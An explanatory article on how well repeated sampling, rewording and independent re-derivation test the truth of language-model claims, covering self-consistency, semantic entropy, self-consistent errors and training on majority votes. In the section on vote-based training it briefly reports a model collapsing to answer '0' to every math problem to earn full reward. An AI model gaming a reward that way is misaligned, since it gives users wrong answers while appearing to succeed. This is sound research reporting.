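# Testing whether model-generated claims survive rewording and independent re-derivation

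## What it means for a claim to survive a test

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write fluent text whether or not it is true. People who use their answers often can't look them up, because the question is new or because looking it up would take as much effort as doing the work themselves. A common substitute is to ask the model the same question again, reword the question, or have another person, program or model work out the result independently. An answer survives the test if it comes back the same. But it can come back the same because it is true or because the same mistake was repeated, and these tests differ a good deal in how well they distinguish the two.

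### One answer is one draw

A model generates text in small units called tokens, mostly words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a procedure called sampling picks one at random according to those probabilities. The chosen token is added to the text and the next step begins. A finished answer is therefore one draw from a very large set of possible answers, some much more probable than others, and asking again produces another draw.

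A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so the same question should always produce the same answer. In practice it often does not. Thinking Machines' engineering essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to the way servers process many users' requests together in batches. Batch size changes with traffic, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which can tip the choice between two nearly equally probable tokens. If an answer changes after a tester rewords the question, the cause may therefore be ordinary variation between runs rather than the new wording.

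### Cutting an answer into claims

A claim is a single statement produced by a model that is definite enough to be true or false. Most answers contain many claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) had models write biographies, then split them into short statements with one piece of information each. ChatGPT's sentences contained an average of 4.4 of these statements, and 40% of sentences mixed supported statements with unsupported ones, so a single verdict on any of those sentences would have been wrong about part of it.

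The error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per response. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering 2025 models, 12.9% of GPT-4o's claims were incorrect, but 20.6% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim.

Researchers disagree about how finely to divide a sentence into claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) asks that each claim contain at most one independently verifiable assertion, and that the claims together cover the original sentence, keep every person or thing it names, and not nearly duplicate one another. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that the first requirement has no clear endpoint. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits sensibly into two claims, but one could keep splitting until one reached "California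 exists". They care more about context. From a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles, one might extract "John Smith supports government regulations". A fact-checker could then find Smith opposing regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate. By their criterion, missing context matters if supplying it would flip the verdict. Context matters at least as much in repeated testing, since two tests of a vague claim may give different results only because they checked different things.

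### Rewording, re-derivation and checking

Take a clinical trial with these results:

| Group | Patients | Relapses |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 500 | 70 |
| Control | 500 | 100 |

A model reads the table and states that treatment cut relapse risk by 30%. The numerical claim is that the risk of relapse was 30% lower among treated patients than among controls, and this is true. The word "cut" also implies that the treatment caused the difference. Arithmetic on the table cannot settle whether it did, because the answer depends on how the trial assigned its patients.

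A *rewording*, or paraphrase, puts the same question or claim in different words without changing the correct answer. "The treated patients' risk was 0.7 times that of the controls" is a rewording of the relapse claim. "The risk fell by 30 percentage points" shares most of the original's words but has a different meaning, because it would require the risk to drop from 20% to minus 10%. A model should accept the first sentence and reject the second, and a tester who mistook the second for a paraphrase would wrongly count that as a failure.

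*Re-derivation* means working out the result again from the premises or data without seeing the earlier answer or its reasoning. Here it takes three divisions: 70 out of 500 is 14%, 100 out of 500 is 20%, and 14 divided by 20 is 0.7, a reduction of 30%.

*Checking* means judging an answer or argument that is already in view, and it is easy to confuse with re-derivation. Suppose the model supports its claim by pointing out that relapses went from 100 to 70, which is 30% fewer. A reader who checks this argument will probably accept it. The figure is right, but only because the two groups are the same size. With 400 controls instead of 500, the control risk would be 25% and the true reduction 44%, but the same argument would still give 30%. Someone who starts from the table and sets out to compare risks has to divide by the group sizes, so they are more likely to notice the problem, though they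 could still take the same shortcut.

### Stability and truth

An answer is stable if it keeps coming back when one repeats or rewords the question. Whether it is right is a separate matter, which leaves four possible cases. For the relapse question they might look like this:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable** | "30% lower" on every try | "6% lower" on every try, from subtracting 14 from 20 |
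| **Unstable** | "30% lower" this time, other figures on other tries | "43% lower" this time, other figures on other tries |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, collected data that can fill in such a table for current models. They took 30 contracts and one statement about each, and asked whether the contract supported the statement, contradicted it or did not mention it. Each model answered every item twelve times, in four layouts of the request with three tries apiece. The layouts varied which other statements were visible, which answers the model had to give and in what order; the wording of the statement itself stayed fixed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was right all twelve times on 22 items, gave the same wrong answer all twelve times on 6, and changed its answer on 2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 the counts were 24, 1 and 5. Together with the models'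 average accuracies, these counts fix where each of the 360 answers falls:

| | GPT-6 Astra, right | GPT-6 Astra, wrong | Claude Sonnet 5, right | Claude Sonnet 5, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Same answer all 12 times** | 264 | 72 | 288 | 12 |
| **Answer changed** | 11 | 13 | 24 | 36 |

GPT-6 Astra was the more stable model and the less accurate one. Of its 85 wrong answers, 72 were stable.

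Repetition exposes the bottom row, including answers that are right by luck, which an overall score can hide completely. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, tested older open models on medical multiple-choice questions and shuffled the options. Llama2-13B-Chat scored about 35% every time, with a standard deviation of 0.23 percentage points, yet it changed its answer on roughly 60% of the questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) describes the same pattern under paraphrase, where some correct answers are lost, some incorrect ones become correct, and the total barely changes. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that a right answer that depends on the form of the prompt deserves as much caution as a wrong one.

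A stable wrong answer is hard to catch because it looks the same to a user as a stable right answer. One medical question concerned a woman 28 weeks pregnant with possible Lyme disease. Llama3-8B picked different drugs when the order of the options changed, which would put any user on guard. Llama3-8B-Instruct picked tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Ganesh and colleagues examined several automatic methods for detecting false output and found that the scores separated stable answers from unstable ones much more reliably than right answers from wrong ones.

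A model can repeat a wrong answer for several reasons. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists a memorized rule of thumb, a shared misconception and a preference for an option in a certain position, any of which can affect every sample in the same way. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), new samples were worded differently but often kept the same misconception. For four of the nine errors found in a DeepSeek model's answers, all three further samples agreed with the wrong answer.

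Stable answers are still right more often than unstable ones on the whole, but the advantage shrinks, and can reverse, as questions get harder. On graduate-level science questions, Ding drew 50 answers per question from the 2025 model GPT-4.1; where at least 80% of them agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) looked at models carrying out multi-step tasks. Among 61 cases of consistent behavior on the hard tasks, 52 ended in an answer marked wrong, and about 70% of those were real commitments to a wrong answer. Harder questions are also where people most want a test. (Measures that use the whole spread of repeated answers, such as their entropy, face the same difficulty, since a stable error has no spread.)

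### How much a pass is worth

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, has long argued that a hypothesis must do more than agree with the data to pass a test. *Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2025) adds a second condition, that the hypothesis would probably not have passed so well if it were false. By that standard, a model that repeats "6% lower" twelve times has barely tested the figure.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a test result supports a claim. It is the probability of the result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Medicine uses it for diagnostic tests, and *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* explains that the ratio for a positive result is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. Only the relative size of the two probabilities matters, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios,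 Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* explains in full. Even if nearly all true claims pass a test, one therefore needs to know what proportion of false claims also pass before relying on it.

Imagine 200 claims like the one about relapses, 100 true and 100 false, and a tester who holds the answer key, the known correct answers against which one can judge the test itself. The figures are invented:

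| Test | True claims that pass | False claims that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Passing claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 90 | 60 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Re-derivation from the table | 90 | 9 | 10 | 91% |

Multiplying the ratio by the odds before the test gives the odds after it. Here the odds were even, 1 to 1, so a pass on the rewording test makes them 1.5 to 1, or a 60% chance that the claim is true. Had 90% of the claims been true at the start, a pass would have raised the odds from 9 to 1 to 13.5 to 1, or 93%, a rise of only three percentage points. A failure on the rewording test is more informative in this example than a pass. It happens to 10 true claims and 40 false ones, a ratio of 0.25, and lowers even odds to 1 to 4, or 20%. Medical researchers usually regard ratios of 2 to 5 as a small shift, 5 to 10 as a moderate one and anything above 10 as large. *Efficacy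 of the visual cognitive assessment test*, a meta-analysis of a dementia test, uses this scale.

One can calculate the likelihood ratio for the contract data in the same way. Each of the 360 answers passes if the other eleven answers to the same item match it. For GPT-6 Astra, 96% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones pass, a ratio of about 1.1. For Claude Sonnet 5, 92% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones pass, a ratio of 3.7. Thirty items is a very small sample, and Sonnet's ratio was nearer 2.1 on the 93 further contracts that Zhang and colleagues gave it. Still, the test provided almost no evidence about whether Astra's answers were right and some evidence about Sonnet's, so a likelihood ratio measured on one model may not carry over to another.

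Mayo objects to relying on the ratio alone. In the use she criticizes, the ratio is the same whether someone planned the test in advance or chose it after seeing the results. A tester who tries ten rewordings and reports the one under which the answer held has run a far weaker test than the report suggests, so the pass rates have to describe the whole procedure, including the selection. She also objects that a ratio can compare a hypothesis with an implausible rival. Seeing one white swan favors "90% of swans are white" infinitely over "all swans are black", but does little to rule out other percentages. Comparing "true" with "false" includes every rival, but "false" covers very different kinds of error. A slip in division seldom survives a second attempt, while a consistent confusion between percent and percentage points may survive every attempt. The 60 in the table above is an average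 over some mixture of such errors, and a different mixture would give a different ratio. For the same reason, multiplying the ratios of several tests together is safe only if the tests do not tend to pass the same false claims.

### Errors that go together

Two different models can agree on a false claim, just as two draws from the same model can. If each model is sometimes wrong, both will sometimes be wrong on the same item by chance. Error correlation is the degree to which they are wrong on the same items more often than their error rates alone would produce. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term false agreement for two models accepting the same false claim. Its frequency depends on how often each model errs and how strongly their errors are correlated. When the correlation is high, a second model's agreement adds little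 evidence, because the second model was likely to be wrong wherever the first was.

The common cause may lie outside the models. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026), which concerns the extraction of loan terms from company filings, divides each system's error into a part unique to that system and a part shared by all the systems. It shows that comparing raw outputs reveals only the unique part. The shared part may come from a rule in the software that prepares the documents. For example, if a program copying the relapse table changed 100 to 10, every model working from the copy would calculate a control risk of 2% and agree that the treatment made patients seven times as likely to relapse.

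## Asking the same question repeatedly

The simplest way to test a claim is to ask the same model the same question again, which requires no answer key or second model. Repeating the question also measures how often the answer changes when the wording stays the same, which is the noise baseline for a rewording test. Researchers have used repetition to pick better answers, to flag false ones and, more recently, to train models without an answer key. All three uses assume that the answer a model repeats most is usually right.

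### Voting over samples

In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 such responses to each question and kept the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it. They called this method self-consistency and expected it to work because a hard problem usually has several valid routes to its one right answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different wrong answers.

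On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The much smaller UL2-20B improved only from 4.1% to 7.3%. On a task of joining the last letters of four words, UL2 scored 0% with or without voting, since a vote can't select an answer the model hardly ever produces. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each response by the probability the model gave it. With probabilities adjusted for length, PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K, about the same as with equal votes, because it gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities.

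Voting needs answers that a program can match, such as a number or a letter. Two biographies of the same person will almost never match word for word, so longer text needs another measure of agreement.

### Comparing a passage with further samples

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages on 238 subjects, mostly people. For each subject they generated one main passage at temperature 0 and 20 more at temperature 1, then scored every sentence of the main passage by how well the other 20 supported it. They reasoned that a model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will almost always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", whereas no continuation of "John Smith is a" is strongly favored, so the occupation will differ from sample to sample.

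SelfCheckGPT tests five measures of how well the samples support a sentence, from simple word statistics to asking a language model. In the last, the model reads the samples one at a time and answers whether each supports the sentence. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's score is the average over the samples. A sentence that gets a yes for 15 of the 20 samples and a no for the other five would score 0.25. Human annotators had found something false in 73% of the 1,908 sentences, and SelfCheckGPT picked out the false sentences considerably better than methods based on GPT-3's token probabilities.

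### Semantic entropy

Entropy is a direct measure of how much a set of answers varies. It is zero when all the answers are the same and grows as they spread out. But entropy over exact wordings is misleading, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) proposed computing it over meanings instead. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed the method further and tested it widely.

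The calculation takes three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, which a second language model usually judges.
3. Find the share p of the answers in each group, multiply each share by its natural logarithm, add up the results and reverse the sign. In symbols, the entropy is −Σ p ln p.

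Suppose a model answers the relapse question from the previous section ten times, and the answers fall into three groups:

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| "30% lower", "0.7 times the control risk" | 7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| "6% lower" | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| "43% lower" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| **Total** | 10 | 1 | 0.802 |

The entropy is about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). It would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning, and would reach its maximum of ln 10, or 2.30, if all ten had different meanings. The formula uses only the sizes of the groups, so it doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. If seven answers had been "6% lower" and two "30% lower", the entropy would still be 0.80, and ten repetitions of "6% lower" would give zero, as would ten repetitions of the right answer.

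This version only counts answers, so it works with any model. The original version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the responses in each group, which requires access to those probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

They tested semantic entropy on trivia, general knowledge, life science and math questions, using ten answers per question and models from 2023 such as Llama 2. They withheld the reference passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given the passages. They measured how well each method detects errors by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for both entropy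 over wordings and a classifier trained on the models' internal states.

The grouping step can go wrong. Asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer. For longer text, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies into single claims and wrote questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question, so that variation in which facts the model mentioned would not be mistaken for uncertainty about those facts.

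Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch *confabulations*, which they define as answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one try and a different variant on the next. They say the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception in training. Other descriptions of the method can omit this limit. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a perspectives article, calls the method "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows" and says that answers on which the samples agree are more trustworthy.

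### How well agreement predicts correctness now

Developers still build on all three methods. *SelfCheck-Eval*, for instance, compares a response with further samples much as SelfCheckGPT does, and *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* continues the work on semantic uncertainty. Many systems also use agreement to decide whether to trust an answer, decline to give one or pass the question to a more expensive model. Voting was invented for a different purpose, raising average accuracy, and it can do that substantially even if the size of the majority is a poor guide to which answers are right.

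Ding tested agreement in this second role, using data from 53 students in a graduate computer science course. Each student ran a set of questions through two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, or through one version with two kinds of prompt. The students collected 50 answers per question, 265,000 in all. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

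For each model and benchmark, Ding calculated the rank correlation between the share of answers that agreed with the majority and whether the majority was right. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect relationship and 0 would mean none. The correlations were positive but not strong, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. They were mostly lower on GPQA, where even random guesses would often agree.

The GPQA results also allow one to calculate a likelihood ratio, treating agreement of at least 80% as a pass:

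| Model | Majority answers that are right | Questions that pass | Passing answers that are wrong | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain of thought | 58% | 59% | 28% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% | 1.2 |

The full GPT-4.1 passed most often, but its passes were the least informative about whether an answer was right. About 83% of its right answers reached 80% agreement, as did about 71% of its wrong ones. Even the best ratio in the table, 1.9, is below what medical researchers would regard as a small shift.

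Many of these errors recurred across batches of samples. The students wrote their own prompts, and on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who tried them. Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Repeating a question with its options in a fixed order cannot reveal this effect. Some GPQA questions look ambiguous or mislabeled, so a few of the errors may be faults in the questions or answer key, and the models may be somewhat better than they appear.

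GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main audit did not include models trained to reason at length before answering. In a smaller check, Ding sampled ten answers to each of 48 GPQA questions from three newer Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did much better than any model in the main audit, with a correlation of 0.74 and errors in 20% of its high-agreement answers. Claude Opus 4.7's answers agreed more often, passing on 88% of questions, but 36% of those answers were wrong, which gives a ratio of about 1.3. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, was wrong in 43% of its high-agreement answers.

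Ding emphasizes that the most consistent model in each family was overconfident. But the middle model did best in both families on GPQA, so agreement does not simply become less informative as models grow. The contract data in the previous section showed a similar gap between two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

On 50 GPQA questions, Ding compared agreement among repeated answers with GPT-4.1 mini's stated confidence and with the probability the model assigned to its answer being true. Agreement correlated best with correctness, though with so few questions the differences could be due to chance. Agreement also saved money in a simulation that stopped sampling once a consensus had formed. The vote was right just as often with 60% fewer samples.

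### Errors that repetition cannot catch

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, directly studied stable errors, which they call *self-consistent errors*. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent, and otherwise as inconsistent. The definition is strict but depends on the number of samples. A wrong answer that a model gives 95% of the time still has a 46% chance of appearing 15 times in a row, so some of the errors counted as self-consistent would probably turn out to be inconsistent if more samples were drawn.

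They counted inconsistent and self-consistent errors on science and trivia questions in nine models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in the larger models. Self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. These models are from 2024, but the pattern would explain why a more capable model can be harder to test by repetition, since it makes fewer of the errors that repetition catches.

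Tan and colleagues then tested four types of error detector, each on one set of questions where all the wrong answers were self-consistent and another where all were inconsistent. The ranges cover four models and two sets of questions:

| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
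| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones, where it usually did worse than chance. It scores a self-consistent error as nearly as certain as possible, and therefore as more certain than any correct answer that varies a little between samples.

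The trained classifier held up best, but it needs labeled examples and access to the model's internals. It also scored lower, at 0.69 to 0.79 on self-consistent errors, when the researchers trained it on one set of questions and tested it on the other. Results improved throughout when the classifier also received the internal states of a second model reading the same answer, which is relevant to the later question of whether different models make the same mistakes.

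### Using agreement as a training reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it produce several responses, giving each a reward, and adjusting the model so that highly rewarded responses become more likely. On math problems, the reward is normally 1 if the answer matches an answer key and 0 if it doesn't. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) replaces the key with the majority answer among the responses. Every response that matches it gets a reward of 1, so the model learns to give the majority answer.

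He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out what this does to the answers to a single problem. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. Training usually includes a penalty, with strength β, for moving far from the model's current behavior. The best possible update under that penalty multiplies the probability of every majority response by e^(1/β) and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The new probability of the majority answer is

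p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p),

which amounts to multiplying its odds by e^(1/β) in each round. Suppose this factor is 2 and the model's most common answer to the relapse question is the wrong one:

| Round | "6% lower" (wrong) | "30% lower" (right) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 67% | 20% | 13% |
| 2 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 3 | 89% | 7% | 4% |
| 5 | 97% | 2% | 1% |

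Real training takes only part of each step, so it moves in the same direction but more slowly. He and colleagues prove that the probability of the initial majority answer approaches 1 as long as it keeps winning the vote and each update raises its probability. With few samples per round, a close runner-up could win a vote by luck and take over. The formula does not depend on whether the majority answer is right.

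This also makes repetition useless as a test, because once a model answers each question the same way every time, right and wrong answers pass equally often and the likelihood ratio is 1. Ding suggests that ordinary training after the initial text-prediction stage may have a milder version of this effect, by concentrating probability on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right, but did not test the cause.

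### When training on votes collapses

Rewarding a model for matching its own majority answer often helps at first. If the right answer is the most common one but appears in only, say, 45% of samples, training makes the model give it nearly every time. He et al. trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on about 17,000 math problems, and for a while majority rewards matched or beat rewards from the answer key on three sets of competition problems. Then the model's accuracy fell even as its answers grew more consistent. They varied the learning settings and tried four other rewards based on the model's own confidence, but nearly every run eventually got worse. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

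The formula for a single problem does not fully explain such a fall. If the answers to each problem only settled on their initial majority, accuracy would match that of the original vote, which is usually higher than that of a single answer. But the same parameters produce the answers to every problem, so training on some problems changes the answers to others, and a model can learn to give consistent answers that have nothing to do with the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, describe the extreme case of a model that answers "0" to every math problem and earns the full reward each time.

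Collapse depended on the number of problems and on the model. In 600 steps, He and colleagues saw no collapse with 32 or 128 problems, but runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. They suggest that a model can absorb a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set changes its overall behavior. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 steps and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200. A version of Qwen2.5-1.5B further trained in reasoning earned accurate rewards more than 80% of the time throughout.

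One remedy is to stop the model from abandoning its less common answers. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) added a bonus for rare answers while training a small math model on 128 problems, chosen so that the model's initial majority answer was wrong on half of them. Without the bonus, the model came to give the same answer almost every time on 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked. With a large enough bonus, this happened on less than 2%. The bonus also raised the share of problems where the right answer appeared at least once in 32 samples from 56% to 71%, but it lowered the accuracy of a single answer from 48% to 37%. Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified model of one problem, that a bonus which treats all answers alike never changes the order of their probabilities, so it can keep a right minority answer available but cannot make it the most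 probable.

Overturning a wrong majority requires evidence other than how often each answer appears. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model translate each response's reasoning into a short program and run it. Responses whose answers matched the program's result counted for more than one vote. On problems from the 2024 AIME, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B was 7.7% before training, 15.8% after training on plain votes and 20.8% after training on the weighted votes. On MATH-500, an easier set of problems, the weighting added only 1.6 points to a score of 73.0%, less than the variation between runs.

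### Why wrong votes can still teach the right thing

Some results do not fit the idea that training on votes only reinforces what a model already believes about each problem. He et al. trained a model on 32 problems whose majority answers were nearly all wrong, and it still improved on other problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how this can happen.

In each training step, a model learns from a batch of problems. Each problem contributes a gradient, a list of how far and in which direction to move each parameter, and the training program adds the gradients together. At common batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from other problems in the batch. The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on whether their errors add up or cancel out.

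Suppose the majority answer is wrong on 64 of the 256 problems in a batch, and each wrong majority adds an error of length 1 to the gradient. If the errors point in unrelated directions, their sum has a length of about 8, the square root of 64. If they all point the same way, it has a length of 64. The useful parts of the gradients share a direction, so their sum grows in proportion to the batch size and soon outweighs scattered errors. Errors that share a direction grow just as fast, so a larger batch doesn't remove them.

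Wilson and colleagues checked this by computing the updates from votes and from an answer key on the same responses. They compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. After correction for the noise in finite batches, the cosine was about 1 in all five models they tested. They then took the answer-key rewards for one model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and deliberately reversed some of them:

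| Source of wrong rewards | Responses with a wrong reward | Cosine with the answer-key update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Rewards reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Rewards reversed by a rule about length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Rewards reversed by a rule about length | 31.4% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1. The rule reversed the rewards for the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. At the same error rate, random mistakes left the direction of learning intact, while systematic mistakes nearly destroyed it. Errors in majority votes had a similar effect to random mistakes because the model's errors on these math problems were mostly specific to each problem. Wilson and colleagues expect majority votes to do worse when one misconception affects many questions.

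The two rewards pointed training in the same direction at each step but led to different results. In separate runs on the same problems, 20 steps of training raised Qwen3-4B-Base's single-answer accuracy on MATH-500 by 24 percentage points with votes and 26 with the answer key. But the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers rose from 74.7% to only 77.2% with votes, compared with 84.5% with the answer key. Training on votes had mainly taught the model to give on the first try an answer it would have reached by voting anyway. It also corrected some wrong majorities: of the 66 hardest problems that the model originally got wrong by vote, it got 13 right after training, about three times as many as new samples alone would produce.

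The 20-step runs are much shorter than those in which He and colleagues saw late collapse, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Over nine of the steps, Wilson and colleagues found that errors from wrong votes had begun to accumulate slightly faster than unrelated errors would. They expect voting to fail once a model has returned to the same problems often enough for these errors to build up. That fits the collapse after about four passes through 17,000 problems, but not the runs on 32 problems, which the model saw hundreds of times without collapsing. As He and colleagues suggest, repeated training may fix the wrong answers to those 32 problems in place while leaving the rest of the model's behavior mostly unchanged. Neither study tests the two explanations against each other.

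## How to design a rewording test

Rewording a question can expose a consistent error that asking the same question again would miss, if the error depends on the wording. But the answer may also change because the rewording accidentally changed the question's meaning, or because the model sometimes gives different answers to the same wording. Most of the work in designing a rewording test goes into ruling out these two explanations.

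Thomas and Thomas (2026) ran the whole procedure in *FormInv* and described in detail what went wrong. They took 103 theorems from a library written for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and had GPT-4o restate each one in about six ways. They then asked nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each version was true. Most of their results come from a first edition with 50 of the theorems. The Lean proofs cover the original statements but not the 657 rewordings, which needed separate checks.

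### Fixing the claim and rewording it

Before rewording a claim, a tester should write down what has to stay the same. For the relapse claim, that means the full statement ("the risk of relapse was 30% lower among treated patients than among controls in this trial"), the table that supports it and the answers that will count as agreement. The tester should also record any conventions the claim depends on. For example, Lean defines the square root of a negative number as 0, so "the square root of every real number is at least 0" is true in Lean, but a reader who learned that negative numbers have no real square root could object. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted this theorem in one form and rejected an equivalent form with the inequality written the other way around. Those answers are inconsistent, but it isn't obvious which one is wrong unless the convention is stated.

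Thomas and Thomas sorted their rewordings into eight types. Some of them are easy to apply to the relapse claim:

| Type | Mathematical example | Relapse claim |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym | "remainder of zero" for "no remainder" | "The chance of relapse was 30% lower…" |
| Word order | 0 ≤ √x for √x ≥ 0 | "Compared with controls, treated patients had a 30% lower risk" |
| Notation | n % n for n mod n | "Relative risk = 0.70" |
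| Definition unpacked | "has exactly two positive divisors" for "is prime" | "The share of treated patients who relapsed was 0.7 times the share of controls who did" |

The other types of rewording change quantifiers such as "every", switch between active and passive voice, replace connectives such as "if and only if", or restate the claim in different mathematical vocabulary. *The Wording Effect* (2026) also varies tone and the names of the people or things in a problem.

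Recording the type of each rewording lets a tester see whether a model struggles with one type in particular, although small samples can mislead. In the 50-theorem edition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 16.7% of the items that reversed a comparison, and GPT-4o failed none. In the full edition, Sonnet's failure rate on these items was 8.3%, or two out of 24. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found little difference between types of change and concluded that they mostly act as interchangeable sources of noise.

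Testers often discard rewordings that barely differ from the original. *Same Question, Different Answers*, for example, keeps a rewording only if the words it shares with the original make up less than 80% of the shorter text. This filter suits ordinary prose, but it would remove many useful rewordings that change the word order, since these can keep every word.

### How a rewording can change the meaning

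Thomas and Thomas told GPT-4o to preserve the exact logical content of each theorem. They audited 15 of the rewordings that changed a connective and found that seven (47%) were wrong. A typical theorem is that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o changed this to a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". That adds the converse, which is false because 2 divides 1 + 1 but does not divide 1. Models that rejected the reworded statement were right, but a tester who trusted the rewording would have marked them wrong.

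A rewording changes a claim's *scope* when the new sentence covers more or less than the old one. "The treatment lowers relapse risk by 30%" broadens the relapse claim by extending a result from one trial to patients in general. Changing from active to passive can also reverse a relationship. In one theorem, zero divides a number only if that number is zero, but GPT-4o reworded "zero divides n" as "n is divided by zero", which is undefined.

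A rewording can also lose a condition. One theorem concerned structures where the order of addition does not matter. GPT-4o wrote out the definition without that property, followed by the question of whether a + b equals b + a. In another case, it dropped the restriction to ordered number systems, so a statement about absolute values also covered complex numbers, for which it is false. "Treated patients had 30% fewer relapses" leaves out group size but is still true of the relapse table, so checking only whether the sentence is true would miss the omission.

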